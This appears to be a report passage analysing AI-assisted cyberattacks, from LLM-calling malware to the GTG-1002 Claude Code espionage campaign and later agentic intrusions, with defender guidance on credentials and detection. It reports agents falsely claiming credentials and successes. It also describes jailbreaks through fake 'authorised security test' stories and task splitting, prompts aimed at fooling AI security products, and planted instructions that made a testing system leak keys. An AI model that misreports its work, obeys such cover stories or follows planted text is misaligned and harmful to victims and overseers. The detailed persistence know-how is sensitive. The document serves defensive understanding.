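The agents in these tests send commands into the network from outside, whereas malware that calls a model is already on the victim's machine. It sends a request to a model over the internet and uses the reply. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) described the first such malware that Google had seen.

PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program, is a script that poses as an installer and sends requests to Gemini, Google's model, for code that antivirus software won't recognise. One version requests a complete rewrite of the script every hour. The program is also designed to save the new copy in the Startup folder, so that Windows runs it after each restart. If this worked, hashes and signatures could fail to detect it, much as they failed to detect metamorphic viruses. Those viruses needed rewriting code written by their creators,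 while PROMPTFLUX uses the model to do the rewriting. However, the self-update function was disabled in samples that Google examined, and Google judged that the program could not yet compromise a device. The samples therefore don't show that the method defeats scanners in practice.

The Russian state group APT28 used PROMPTSTEAL in live operations against Ukraine, and Google identified it in June 2025. The program is disguised as an image generator. In the background, it sends requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face, for commands that collect details of the computer and copy the user's documents into one folder. It runs the returned commands without checking them, then sends the results to the intruders' server.

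A scanner can't recognise PROMPTSTEAL by its commands, because they are not in the file and the model may word them differently each time. But the malware's behaviour stays much the same, and an image generator that opens a command line, gathers office documents and sends them to an unfamiliar server would match the kind of endpoint rule defenders already had.

QUIETVAULT, also in live use, is the case most directly about credentials. It steals access tokens for GitHub and for NPM, a registry of JavaScript packages, then prompts AI command-line tools already installed on the victim's machine to search it for other secrets. It uploads everything it finds to a public GitHub repository. An ordinary credential stealer looks in places and for formats that its author listed in advance, but a model can also recognise a password in meeting notes or in the settings of a program the author had never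 heard of. This makes it less safe to leave credentials in odd places. As with any stealer, the remedy is to revoke every credential that was on the machine, including those in files the malware was not known to target.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes September 2025 samples of HONESTCUE, a later program that obtains part of its own code from Gemini. The model returns the source code of a second stage, which downloads and starts another piece of malware. HONESTCUE compiles and runs that code in memory, so there is no second-stage file on disk for a scanner to check. Google considers the program a proof of concept by one person or a small group with limited skills.

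The security firm ESET first identified PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones. The program sends Gemini a goal and a description of the current screen, including the position of each button. Gemini replies with a tap or swipe, which the program carries out. ESET found that PROMPTSPY used this method to pin itself in the phone's list of recent apps, a step towards persistence. A fixed series of taps would fail on many phones because their menus vary.

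Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports that the model's goal comes from a separate part of PROMPTSPY, which suggests that the developers planned to use the model for more than pinning the app. PROMPTSPY can also record the victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it, which gives the intruder a credential as well as an implant. Changing the PIN would not help much while the program remains on the device, because it could record the new one. The program is also hard to remove because an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button intercepts the victim's taps. Google does not class PROMPTSPY as either experimental or in live use. It found no app containing the program in its Play store and disabled the accounts and other assets behind it.

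### Prompts, keys and calls to model services

Malware that calls a language model has to carry a prompt, a way to reach the model and usually an API key. Ordinary malware needs none of these, so analysts have new things to look for.

The prompt is often the most informative part of such malware. PROMPTSTEAL's file did not contain the commands, but its prompts described in plain English which information and documents the program was meant to collect, and Google inferred its purpose from them. Prompts also tend to stay fixed while the model's replies change, so an analyst can use a prompt as a signature to search collections of suspicious files for other versions, though this stops working once the author rewords or encrypts the prompt.

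Looking for prompts that sound malicious is less reliable. HONESTCUE's prompts are ordinary programming requests, and Google thinks nobody would consider them malicious out of context. The danger lies in what the program does with the answers. A prompt in a file also does not prove that the file calls a model. FRUITSHELL, another program in live use, contains prompts meant to persuade the defenders' AI security products to let it through.

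An API key links a program to an account at the model provider. Many providers' keys have a recognisable format, so analysts can search files for them, but plenty of harmless software also contains keys. A key found with a prompt and code that runs the model's reply is much stronger evidence of malware that calls a model. PROMPTFLUX contained a hard-coded key, which its author wanted preserved in every hourly rewrite of the code. The provider can look up the requests made with a key and then revoke it, which cuts the program off from the model.

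Revoking PROMPTSPY's Gemini key may not stop it for long, because its operators can send a new one through their command-and-control channel, the link they use to send instructions to infected phones. The key may also be stolen. Google thinks PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen Hugging Face tokens, and its February report describes a thriving black market in AI keys, many taken from badly secured open-source tools. Revoking a stolen key still stops the malware's requests, but the account details lead to another victim rather than the intruder.

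Malware's calls to a model service leave a record on the network, but the service's address is no use as an indicator of compromise in a company whose staff use the same service every day. Identifying the program that made the call is more useful, since a supposed installer or a script in a Startup folder seldom has a reason to contact Gemini. This is harder with QUIETVAULT, which sends its requests through an AI tool that the victim chose to install. The requests may look like the victim's own work, and the malware doesn't need its own API key. If the tool keeps a history, it may contain the prompt.

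The developers of some of these programs left useful evidence by accident. PROMPTFLUX writes the model's replies to a log file in a temporary folder, where an investigator could find the code the malware received. One account uploaded many slightly different samples of HONESTCUE to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus products. Google took this as a sign that a single developer was testing which versions the products caught.

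Malware that a model wrote beforehand never contacts the model while running, so defenders have no key to revoke or call to detect, but its code can contain other traces of the model. Google found two such programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organisations by groups with links to Russia. Both contain large amounts of harmless code as camouflage. Comments in CANFAIL explain which blocks are unused, apparently because the model labelled its own filler, and LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. These oddities make good signatures for a particular program, but an author who notices them can delete them.

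### Consulting a model and directing an intrusion

In PROMPTSTEAL, the author fixed the order of steps in advance and the model only supplied the commands. The model received no information about whether a command had worked, and it could not choose to try another machine. In Incalmo, the model instead chose each step based on earlier results, and fixed programs supplied the commands. The model could therefore abandon the useless web server, find the SSH credentials on another, and determine that they gave access to the databases.

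A program that consults a model can vary its code or commands and still follow a predictable plan, so defenders can study one copy and learn roughly what the others will do. An agent chooses its next step based on what it has just found, so two runs against the same network may take different routes. PROMPTSPY falls somewhere between the two. Its model responds to the current screen, but it can only tap and swipe on one phone, towards a goal it did not set.

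Google's May report also describes a suspected Chinese group that used an agent framework called Hexstrike against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. A separate memory system recorded what the agent had learned about its targets, and the agent switched between reconnaissance tools based on its own reasoning. Unlike malware that calls a language model, such an operation does not need to put the prompts or API key in a file on the victims' machines. They can stay on the intruder's computers, with a copy of the requests at the model provider, and the victim sees only the resulting scans and logins.

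## The espionage campaign run largely by Claude Code, September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and spent ten days investigating. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic believes this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack that ran mostly without human intervention.

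In December 2025, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous uses of its models, testified to Congress about the campaign. His testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He based the attribution on the hidden network through which the group reached Claude, targets that matched known Chinese interests, and the operators' schedule, which followed the Chinese working day with breaks for lunch and national holidays. Anyone can imitate office hours, so the network evidence probably matters most, but Anthropic has not published it.

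### The extortion case of August 2025

A month before it found GTG-1002, Anthropic described a simpler case in its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A criminal labelled GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in one month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude Code scanned thousands of VPN gateways for weak ones, extracted several sets of credentials inside victims' networks and helped the criminal move further in. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. Most ransoms were between $75,000 and $500,000.

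Claude Code can read standing instructions from a text file called CLAUDE.md, so the user does not have to repeat them. The criminal filled this file with preferred methods, rules for choosing targets and a false claim that the work was authorised security testing. Anthropic found that this setup let the agent keep track of compromised credentials as it moved through a network. The agent made many decisions itself, including which data to take, but a person still closely directed each operation.

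### What the agent did and what people decided

GTG-1002 built a program around Claude Code that needed much less direction. An operator entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a credential, and gave them to separate Claude agents. The agents used ordinary security tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the operators posed as staff of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests, and each job looked harmless by itself.

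Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved three kinds of step:

- the move from scanning a target to attacking it
- the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement
- the final choice of which data to take and keep.

In a shorter summary, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. These took little time. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes on review and approval. In another, the agent spent two to six hours on a database theft, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

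The 80 to 90% figure is an estimate based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and Anthropic doesn't explain exactly what it counted. The figure also seems to leave out the work of building the program. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the whole system. People may also make the most important decisions even if they do a small share of the work. Klein said that after Claude listed a target's systems, it did not test them until a person had reviewed the list.

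Klein and Graham both thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten people. This estimate is also rough, but it describes the change more clearly than the percentage does. One operator could run several intrusions in parallel because each needed only a few minutes of attention at a time.

### How the agent collected and tested credentials

Once an operator had approved the attack, the agent looked for credentials inside the victim's network. It queried internal services and took authentication certificates (files that prove a user's or machine's identity) from system settings. It then tried these credentials on other systems, including databases, internal APIs, logging systems and the registries where companies store packaged software. It used the results to work out which credential opened which system and with what privileges.

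The result was a map of which credentials opened which systems and what each one allowed. With it, an intruder can see, for example, that one certificate gives read-only access to the customer database and that a certain service account can change settings on every server. An intruder who has only a list of passwords doesn't know where, or whether, each one works.

Making such a map can leave many failed logins in a company's records. If an agent tries 20 credentials on each of 50 systems, it makes 1,000 login attempts, most of which fail, in about 17 minutes at one attempt per second. A person would probably try only the most likely combinations. A company that collects its login records in one place could notice so many failures across its accounts, but if each system keeps its own records, each shows only 20 attempts. Anthropic does not report how many credentials the agent tried or how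 many attempts failed.

Anthropic's account is slightly unclear about when people stepped in. Anthropic lists approving the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement among the main human decisions, but it also describes credential testing as autonomous. According to Anthropic, people in the credential phase only reviewed what the agent had collected and authorised access to especially sensitive systems. Most likely, the agent could test a login by itself but needed permission to use it to move further into the network. If so, the agent first misused a stolen credential before anyone had reviewed it.

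The database theft shows how quickly stolen credentials can lead to persistence. The agent logged in with a credential it had collected, found the table of user accounts, and copied the account details and password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords). It identified the accounts with the most privileges and created a new user account as a backdoor. Then it downloaded the data and sorted it by intelligence value. Anthropic's outline places human review after all these steps, so the backdoor existed before anyone had approved the theft.

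Resetting the credential that the agent first used would leave the new account in place. The group's tools also included password crackers, which it could run on its own computers to try to recover passwords from the copied hashes. A victim would need to delete the new account and reset the password of every user in the stolen table.

The group wrote little or no malware. It relied mostly on open-source security testing tools, and the agent ran commands from dedicated servers that the group controlled. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many such tools. For much of the campaign, then, victims' antivirus scanners had no unusual file to find. Singer and colleagues had seen little promise in using agents built on an older Claude model to find credentials. GTG-1002's agents found them in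 real networks, though Anthropic gives no success rate.

### Records that outlast a session

Throughout the campaign, the agent kept plain-text markdown files recording the services it discovered, the credentials it collected, the data it took, the techniques it used and the progress of the attack. Some operations lasted several days, and these files let an operator return to one without having to work out what had already happened.

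The files also let one operator take over from another. Anthropic found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations after the first team collected the intelligence it wanted. Human intruders also keep notes and pass on access, but these agents recorded everything as they worked, without taking up an operator's time, and a new agent could use the files immediately.

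Such records help an intruder keep access after a partial clean-up. Suppose the files list 40 working credentials for a company and the systems each one opens. The company discovers the intrusion, deletes the backdoor account and resets the 30 passwords that appear in suspicious login records. A new agent session can start from the files, try all 40 and find that ten still work, without breaking in again or searching for anything. If a different team does this a month later from different servers, investigators may think the intruder is new.

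The victim cannot delete these files, which are on the intruder's computers, but it can make the credentials in them useless by revoking them. As with QUIETVAULT, responders therefore need to revoke every credential the intruder could have read. Tokens that expire within an hour also make the files less useful, because most will have stopped working before the next session.

The files remain usable after the group is banned from Claude, because any model or person can read plain text. Anthropic notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, but it does not say whether it gave them lists of the credentials in the agent's records. Such a list would be very useful to a responder, and Anthropic may be the only party outside the group that can produce one.

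The practice has continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, labelled GTG-10007, who saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so that each session could resume in the middle of a campaign.

### Credentials that did not work

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported having credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham told Congress that Claude also sometimes reported success when it had failed. The operators had to check the results themselves, which used up some of the time the agents had saved. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

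A false credential is easier to catch than most errors, since a single login attempt shows whether it works. An agent that tests every credential should find the mistake itself, provided it reads the result correctly and records it. False claims of success are harder to catch. If the agent writes that it has created a backdoor account when it hasn't, nobody may notice until another team tries to use the account weeks later. Written records make this worse, because the next session may treat a false entry as fact and plan around it.

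Because of these errors, defenders can treat an agent's notes as evidence of what it attempted but not as proof of what it achieved. If an investigator recovers a file that lists 40 stolen credentials, some may never have existed. The company should still revoke all the real ones, but it can't identify them from the file alone. Trying an invented username also leaves a failed login for a nonexistent account, although ordinary typing mistakes do the same.

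Anthropic gives no error rate, so it isn't possible to say how much the false claims slowed the group down. The claims also came from 2025 models. Newer models have since completed AISI's simulated intrusion, which requires working credentials. These models may still make false claims, but such claims no longer prevent every long attack from succeeding, at least on an undefended network.

### What a model provider can see

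Anthropic detected the campaign with automated systems that check how people use its models. These include classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests and YARA rules, text patterns that security analysts more often use to identify malware. One of these systems raised an alert, and human investigators took over. They banned accounts as they found them, informed the authorities and shared technical details with other companies.

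At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is far too fast for a person and was one sign that an agent was doing the work. (Anthropic's summary first gave the rate as thousands per second and corrected this a day later.) The agents also read far more data than they wrote, which suggested that they were analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

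The provider can also see activity against several victims at once. To any one company, the campaign would have looked like an intruder with some stolen credentials. Anthropic could see similar activity against about 30 organisations, but only after its investigators connected the attackers' accounts. The group had split the attack among many accounts, each handling a part that looked harmless.

| Evidence | Model provider | Victim |
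|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including the false cover story | Yes | No |
| Speed of the agent's requests | Yes | Only the resulting scans and logins |
| Attacks on other organisations | Yes, if it can link the accounts | No |
| Logins and changes on the victim's systems | Only what the agent's tools send back | Yes, if it keeps the records |
| Later use of the credentials by people or another model | No | Yes, if it keeps the records |

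Anthropic took up to two weeks to detect the campaign after the first attack it could confirm. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it took so long, Graham said the attackers had used a hidden network, split the work into small parts and deceived the model. Two weeks is quick compared with the years that Volt Typhoon spent inside some victims' networks. But the agent needed only hours to break in or empty a database, so the provider could easily detect an attack only after the data was stolen. Detection by the provider is therefore more useful for finding other victims and stopping the next operation than for preventing the theft.

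Anthropic improved its classifiers after the campaign and began work on an early-warning system for autonomous attacks. According to Guru and colleagues, by June 2026 it was developing ways to detect long chains of autonomous steps, a model's decisions about where to move next in a network, and the use of attack tools through MCP.

Stolen API keys make this kind of detection harder because the intruder's requests are mixed in with the key owner's normal work, though the provider can still read the prompts. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a political activist who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

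If an intruder runs an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer receives no prompts, cannot measure the speed of requests and has no account to ban. Every entry in the table's provider column becomes "no", and defenders have only the victims' records. The agent's role in such intrusions is also likely to be under-reported, since so much of the evidence for GTG-1002 came from the provider.

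Graham also argued for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. He said the group had to use an American model because it was the best available, and that this is why Anthropic could catch it. If Chinese developers had equally capable models without similar safeguards, he said, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." Anthropic has a commercial interest in limiting its Chinese rivals, but his technical point applies to any model that an intruder can run privately. The problem has become more pressing since he spoke, as Kimi K3's complete run in AISI's test shows.

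Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found the group's choice of Claude odd. She argued that a state group that wanted to stay hidden would probably build its own system, so this one may have wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. This is possible, but the group went to considerable trouble to hide its location and split up its work. Graham's explanation, that the group wanted the most capable model, is simpler and fits that behaviour better.

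### Missing indicators and MITRE's entry

Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing detections already covered the techniques, which were all off the shelf. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted more detail. She wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had actually sped up, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were.

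Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later said the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers only part of the criticism, because a hospital or small manufacturer without such an agreement could not check its own records for the group's servers, and the private indicators do not answer Easterly's questions.

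Public indicators would probably have gone out of date quickly, because the group could easily replace its servers. But a list of addresses with dates would have let any organisation usefully search its login records for September 2025, even after the group had changed servers. Anthropic seems to have accepted some of this argument, because its September 2026 report includes indicators for several other operations.

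Beaumont's point about existing detections is fair for single steps, since a scan, a burst of failed logins and a new administrator account can each trigger a rule that defenders already have. But it leaves open whether a security team can respond in time when an agent takes all these steps within a few hours while doing the same to other organisations.

MITRE ATT&CK now has an entry for the campaign. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists it among the changes between version 18 of the catalogue and version 19, which came out on 28 April 2026. The entry maps Anthropic's account to about two dozen standard techniques, including using valid accounts, stealing credentials from files and creating a local account to keep access. Defenders can look up each technique and check whether their company would detect it. Like Anthropic's account, the entry has no indicators of compromise, and it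 repeats Anthropic's findings without independently confirming them.

GTG-1002 was unusual in how its agents linked techniques together and chose the next one, which a list of techniques does not show. Guru and colleagues compared 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale but used only 30 techniques. The median was 16, and several low-risk users exceeded 30. Only 54 of the 832 had used a model for lateral movement. ATT&CK had no category for how agents link and choose techniques, and Anthropic was discussing possible additions with MITRE in June 2026.

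## Criminal and state intrusions using AI agents in 2026

GTG-1002 had to build its own program to run Claude Code against about 30 organisations, but within a year other intruders could download similar programs. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that state services, criminal groups and lone individuals had all adopted this method, some using public attack frameworks such as PentAGI. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Agents did much of the work in between, including most of the search for credentials.

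### Mexican government bodies, December 2025 to January 2026

The security firm Trend Micro found that an intruder it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040 compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. This is probably the Mexican breach that ATT&CK lists, in which Claude Code logged in with compromised credentials. The agent helped at every stage from initial access to lateral movement, and in some cases the intruder stole data.

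The evidence comes from leaked conversations between the intruder and the agent. Like GTG-1002's notes, these conversations show what the agent attempted more reliably than what it achieved.

### An activist with other people's AI keys, spring 2026

A lone French-speaking activist, labelled GTG-50029, used stolen API keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The activist listed 42 organisations and breached at least 14 of them. A purpose-built scanner searched public software packages for AI keys that developers had left inside, and the activist rotated between the working keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' own.

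Sub-agents explored the target sites before and after login, read their code and checked findings from different models. On at least four sites, the activist used a previously unknown flaw in WordPress, the website software, to create an administrator account, so the first entry needed no stolen credential. On one target, the activist later installed a plugin that copied the login details people submitted and stored them for collection. The plugin ran on every page, and the site's dashboard had no way to switch it off.

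The victim has to remove a plugin like this before resetting everyone's passwords. Otherwise, staff type their new passwords into the infected site and the intruder gets those too. The activist also tampered with the victim's backups, so restoring the site from them would have brought the infection back.

### The marimo notebook, 10 May 2026

On 10 May, an intruder entered a notebook in marimo, a browser-based tool for analysing data. The notebook was reachable from the internet and had a known flaw. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026) used commands recorded by the security firm Sysdig to reconstruct what happened next.

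Thirty seconds after connecting, the intruder began searching the machine for credentials and found two for the victim's cloud account. One gave access to the cloud's secrets store, which held a private SSH key. The key gave access to a bastion, a server that staff use to reach internal machines, and a file there contained a database password. The intruder then copied the whole database in under two minutes. Each credential led to the next, as in the Equifax test network that Singer and colleagues built.

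Clark says the whole attack took under an hour, but the times in his timeline add up to 69 minutes. The active work took about 21 minutes. The other 48 were a gap between the end of the notebook session and the first use of a cloud key, when Clark thinks the intruder was moving the stolen values from one set of tools to another.

Clark gives four reasons to think that a model was composing the commands as it went:

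- A comment in Chinese among the commands translates as "See what else we can do", which a finished script would have no need for.
- The commands cut their output short and put separators between results, which helps a program that has to read them back.
- The intruder asked for a database table called "credential" without any evidence on the server about which application the database belonged to.
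- Values from one result, such as the database password, went straight into the next command.

A careful programmer could have written a script with some of these features, and Clark accepts this for the shape of the commands. The guess at a "credential" table is harder to explain that way. The intruder's list of tables resembles that of Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, but no released version of Langflow has a table with that name, so it looks like a model's guess about what such a database would contain. The case for an agent is good, but it is based on inference because nobody has published the model provider's records.

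Use of the cloud keys was also hard to track by address, because the intruder made 12 requests to the secrets store in 22 seconds from 11 different addresses. A rule that counts requests by credential would have counted all 12 together, rather than one or two per address.

Clark does not mention a new account or implant. The intruder may not have needed either, because patching the notebook would not revoke the cloud keys, the SSH key or the database password.

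### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *From Prompting to Autonomy*, the 8 September 2026 edition of its AI Threat Tracker, describes an intrusion from the second quarter of the year. The intruder, probably a financially motivated criminal, broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it to steal credentials from others. The intruder's AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in less than six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

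The intruder built the system from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. Markdown files served as playbooks for scanning for weaknesses and harvesting credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents fixed errors and changed IP addresses without an operator. They could therefore continue after a failed scan, whereas in a conventional operation somebody has to read the error message and correct the command, which can take longer than the scan.

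ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes the prompt as simple. That slightly understates the skill involved, because somebody had to prepare the playbooks before the run. The intruder had also already broken into the cloud, and the six hours cover only planning, building and running the harvest. The playbooks are reusable, though, so another campaign would need a new base but perhaps few changes to the files.

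CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers thought the case mattered because the agents combined existing hacking techniques so quickly and with so little supervision. They saw no new technique in it. A Google analyst told ITPro that criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to".

The intruder also benefited because the scans came from the victim's own addresses. The organisations being scanned saw a legitimate company connecting to them. Its addresses would probably not appear on lists of known malicious ones, and blocking them might cut off a real customer or supplier. Any complaints would go to the first victim. That company had the best chance of noticing early, because a cloud account that suddenly scans thousands of outside systems behaves very differently from one that hosts a website.

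Mandiant traced the campaign and found that the intruder stole credentials quickly, needing the first victim's cloud for only a few hours. The longer-lasting danger was to the owners of the stolen credentials, mostly other organisations whose own machines needed no cleanup. Cleaning the first victim's cloud would stop the scans but would not help those owners, who have to learn of the theft before they can respond.

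### A store of stolen secrets and a model inside the victim's cloud

Google's report also covers a server that managed about 23,800 stolen secrets. The server belonged to a separate operation, so this figure doesn't measure what the agents took in six hours. It doesn't measure the number of victims either, since one company can lose hundreds of secrets and some of them will have expired. The server resembles the credential files that GTG-1002's agents kept, but on a much larger scale.

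UNC6508, an espionage group with suspected links to China, has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. Google suspects that the group installed an open-weight model inside cloud environments it had already breached, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. The model ran on the victim's computers, so the group did not have to send requests to an outside AI provider.

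As with any privately run model, no provider could see the prompts, and there would be no calls to a model service in the victim's network traffic. But a capable model is a very large file and usually needs expensive graphics processors. A victim that monitors its cloud bill or running machines might notice these first.

UNC6508 also kept access to some research networks for more than a year, according to CyberScoop, which reports that Google discovered the group in late 2025 and traced its earliest known compromise to September 2023. Investigators found this access before the finding about the local model. It is evidence of a patient group that later adopted AI, but it doesn't show that a model maintained that access.

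### Eight agents against Taiwan's government, July 2026

In early July 2026, a team of AI agents attacked Taiwanese government systems in 12 waves over about four days. The Israeli security firm Dream found the attackers' working files in a 160-megabyte online archive. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the attackers used two open-source agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw, and told the models that the work was an authorised security test. GTG-1002 had made the same false claim.

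Up to eight sub-agents worked at once, each on its own target or technique. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Between attacks, the agents searched vulnerability databases and published research for techniques that suited the target, a process labelled "Learning Cycles" in their files. They then scanned government IT suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

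According to Security Buzz's *AI Agents Autonomously Breached Taiwan Government Networks in Four Days*, the agents tried the cracked credentials for 85 accounts on every connected internal system, and nearly all the accounts worked through a shared single sign-on service. Single sign-on lets staff use many systems with one login, so one stolen login can give an attacker access to all of those systems.

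The agents also forged a token that bypassed signature checking. Such a token points to a flaw in the system that accepts it, whereas the tokens in the SolarWinds campaign were forged with a stolen key. Replacing the signing key would not help until that flaw was fixed.

Sources disagree about how much the agents decided. SecureWorld's title calls the attack fully autonomous, but Dream called it near-autonomous and stressed the careful human work needed to tune the system and coordinate the agents. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Taiwan's digital ministry described the attack as a hybrid of manual work and AI agents. Dream's and the ministry's descriptions are compatible if people built the system and adjusted it between waves, while the agents ran each wave. Dream's archive is good evidence for that, though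 the attackers' own files may exaggerate what their agents achieved.

Taiwan's government says it found the attack independently. According to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, the ministry said that its monitoring unit detected the activity in July and that a national security institute began issuing alerts on 20 July. The last documented wave had occurred about two weeks before those alerts. The ministry says the affected agencies have completed their response.

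### Criminals who made their own credentials

Anthropic's report describes several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, which Anthropic tracks together as GTG-50014. ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it. One French-speaking member used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. A second program collected stolen GitHub tokens. The app search and the token collection supplied the first credentials for most of that member's confirmed breaches.

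The agents then used one working credential to obtain many more. In one intrusion, the attackers went from a stolen developer token to full administrative control of a company's cloud in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate then copied over 2,100 sets of Microsoft login tokens, covering more than 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic found that AI agents did nearly all of this work.

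These groups also used stolen access to create new credentials, including cloud API keys in victims' accounts, developer keys and forged sessions, so that they could continue after victims rotated the stolen ones. For example, if an intruder uses a stolen developer token to create an API key, that key still works after the company revokes the token, unless someone checks what the token was used to create. Besides revoking every credential the intruder could have read, responders therefore also need a list of every credential created since the intruder first entered.

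The affiliates stole AI keys from several victims and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. The key's owner paid for the requests, which appeared under the owner's name. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, deliberately targeted such keys. This intruder planted instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system disclosed the credentials it held, including production keys for several AI providers. The intruder then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. The stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed.

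### Russian espionage with renewed tokens

The clearest account of AI agents helping an intruder keep its access concerns GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links this intruder to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence group behind the SolarWinds attack. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly governments, diplomats and defence companies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and took email records from at least eight of them.

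It got into many email accounts through device code phishing. Some services let a user log in on a device without a keyboard, such as a television, by typing a short code into a login page on a phone. The intruder starts such a login and persuades the victim to enter the code. The page is genuine, and the victim may well complete multi-factor authentication on it, but the service issues the resulting token to the intruder.

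GTG-20006 kept access to these accounts in two ways. It automatically enrolled its own devices in victims' Microsoft 365 organisations, where an enrolled device can count as trusted. A password reset does not necessarily remove the device, so responders have to find and delete it. GTG-20006 also scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and collected files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

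Access tokens expire quickly, which limits how long an intruder can use stored credentials like those in GTG-1002's notes. Renewing the tokens weakens this defence. Many login services also issue a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens without logging in again. An intruder who holds a refresh token can keep access for as long as the service accepts it.

GTG-20006 relied on implants installed on victims' own machines. Its agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the implants and, if so, rebuilt them until they were no longer detected. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", this could let an intruder replace malware faster than defenders can write signatures for it. Detection rules based on behaviour could still catch the rebuilt implants.

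In North Africa, the group used stolen VPN credentials to take over a government technology authority's central account server and copied its entire credential database. Volt Typhoon did much the same by hand. GTG-20006 was also far from fully autonomous, since a person chose each target. Anthropic observes that a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious compromises in its report.

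### Five ways back in and an 80-page audit

*An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware case investigated by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, but does not date the attack. A criminal used several AI agents to get through a company's defences in under ten hours. Unit 42 thinks this would normally take human teams about two weeks. On the criminal's orders, an agent left an 80-page audit of the company's security, listing dozens of weaknesses it had exploited.

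The agents entered through a public API and searched the company's code for tokens and passwords. Some of these gave them access to the system that stored the company's other secrets, including the main administrative credentials. The agents then took cloud keys through the company's build pipeline and used them to run the company's AI services for the rest of the attack.

They also set up five overlapping forms of persistence:

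| What the intruder used | Why it can survive a partial clean-up |
|---|---|
| SSH keys | An added key works after a password change |
| Serverless functions, small programs the cloud runs on demand | No permanent machine exists to wipe |
| Container restart policies | The platform restarts a program after a responder stops it |
| Cloud identities | The account has its own credentials |
| Build pipelines | The next build can put the intruder's code back |

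Any one of these routes would be familiar to an investigator, but together they make a complete clean-up much less likely. If responders had an independent 90% chance of finding each of the five, they would find all five only about 59% of the time ($0.9^5 \approx 0.59$). Unit 42 adds that agents could maintain and test all of them in parallel, which a human team would find tedious.

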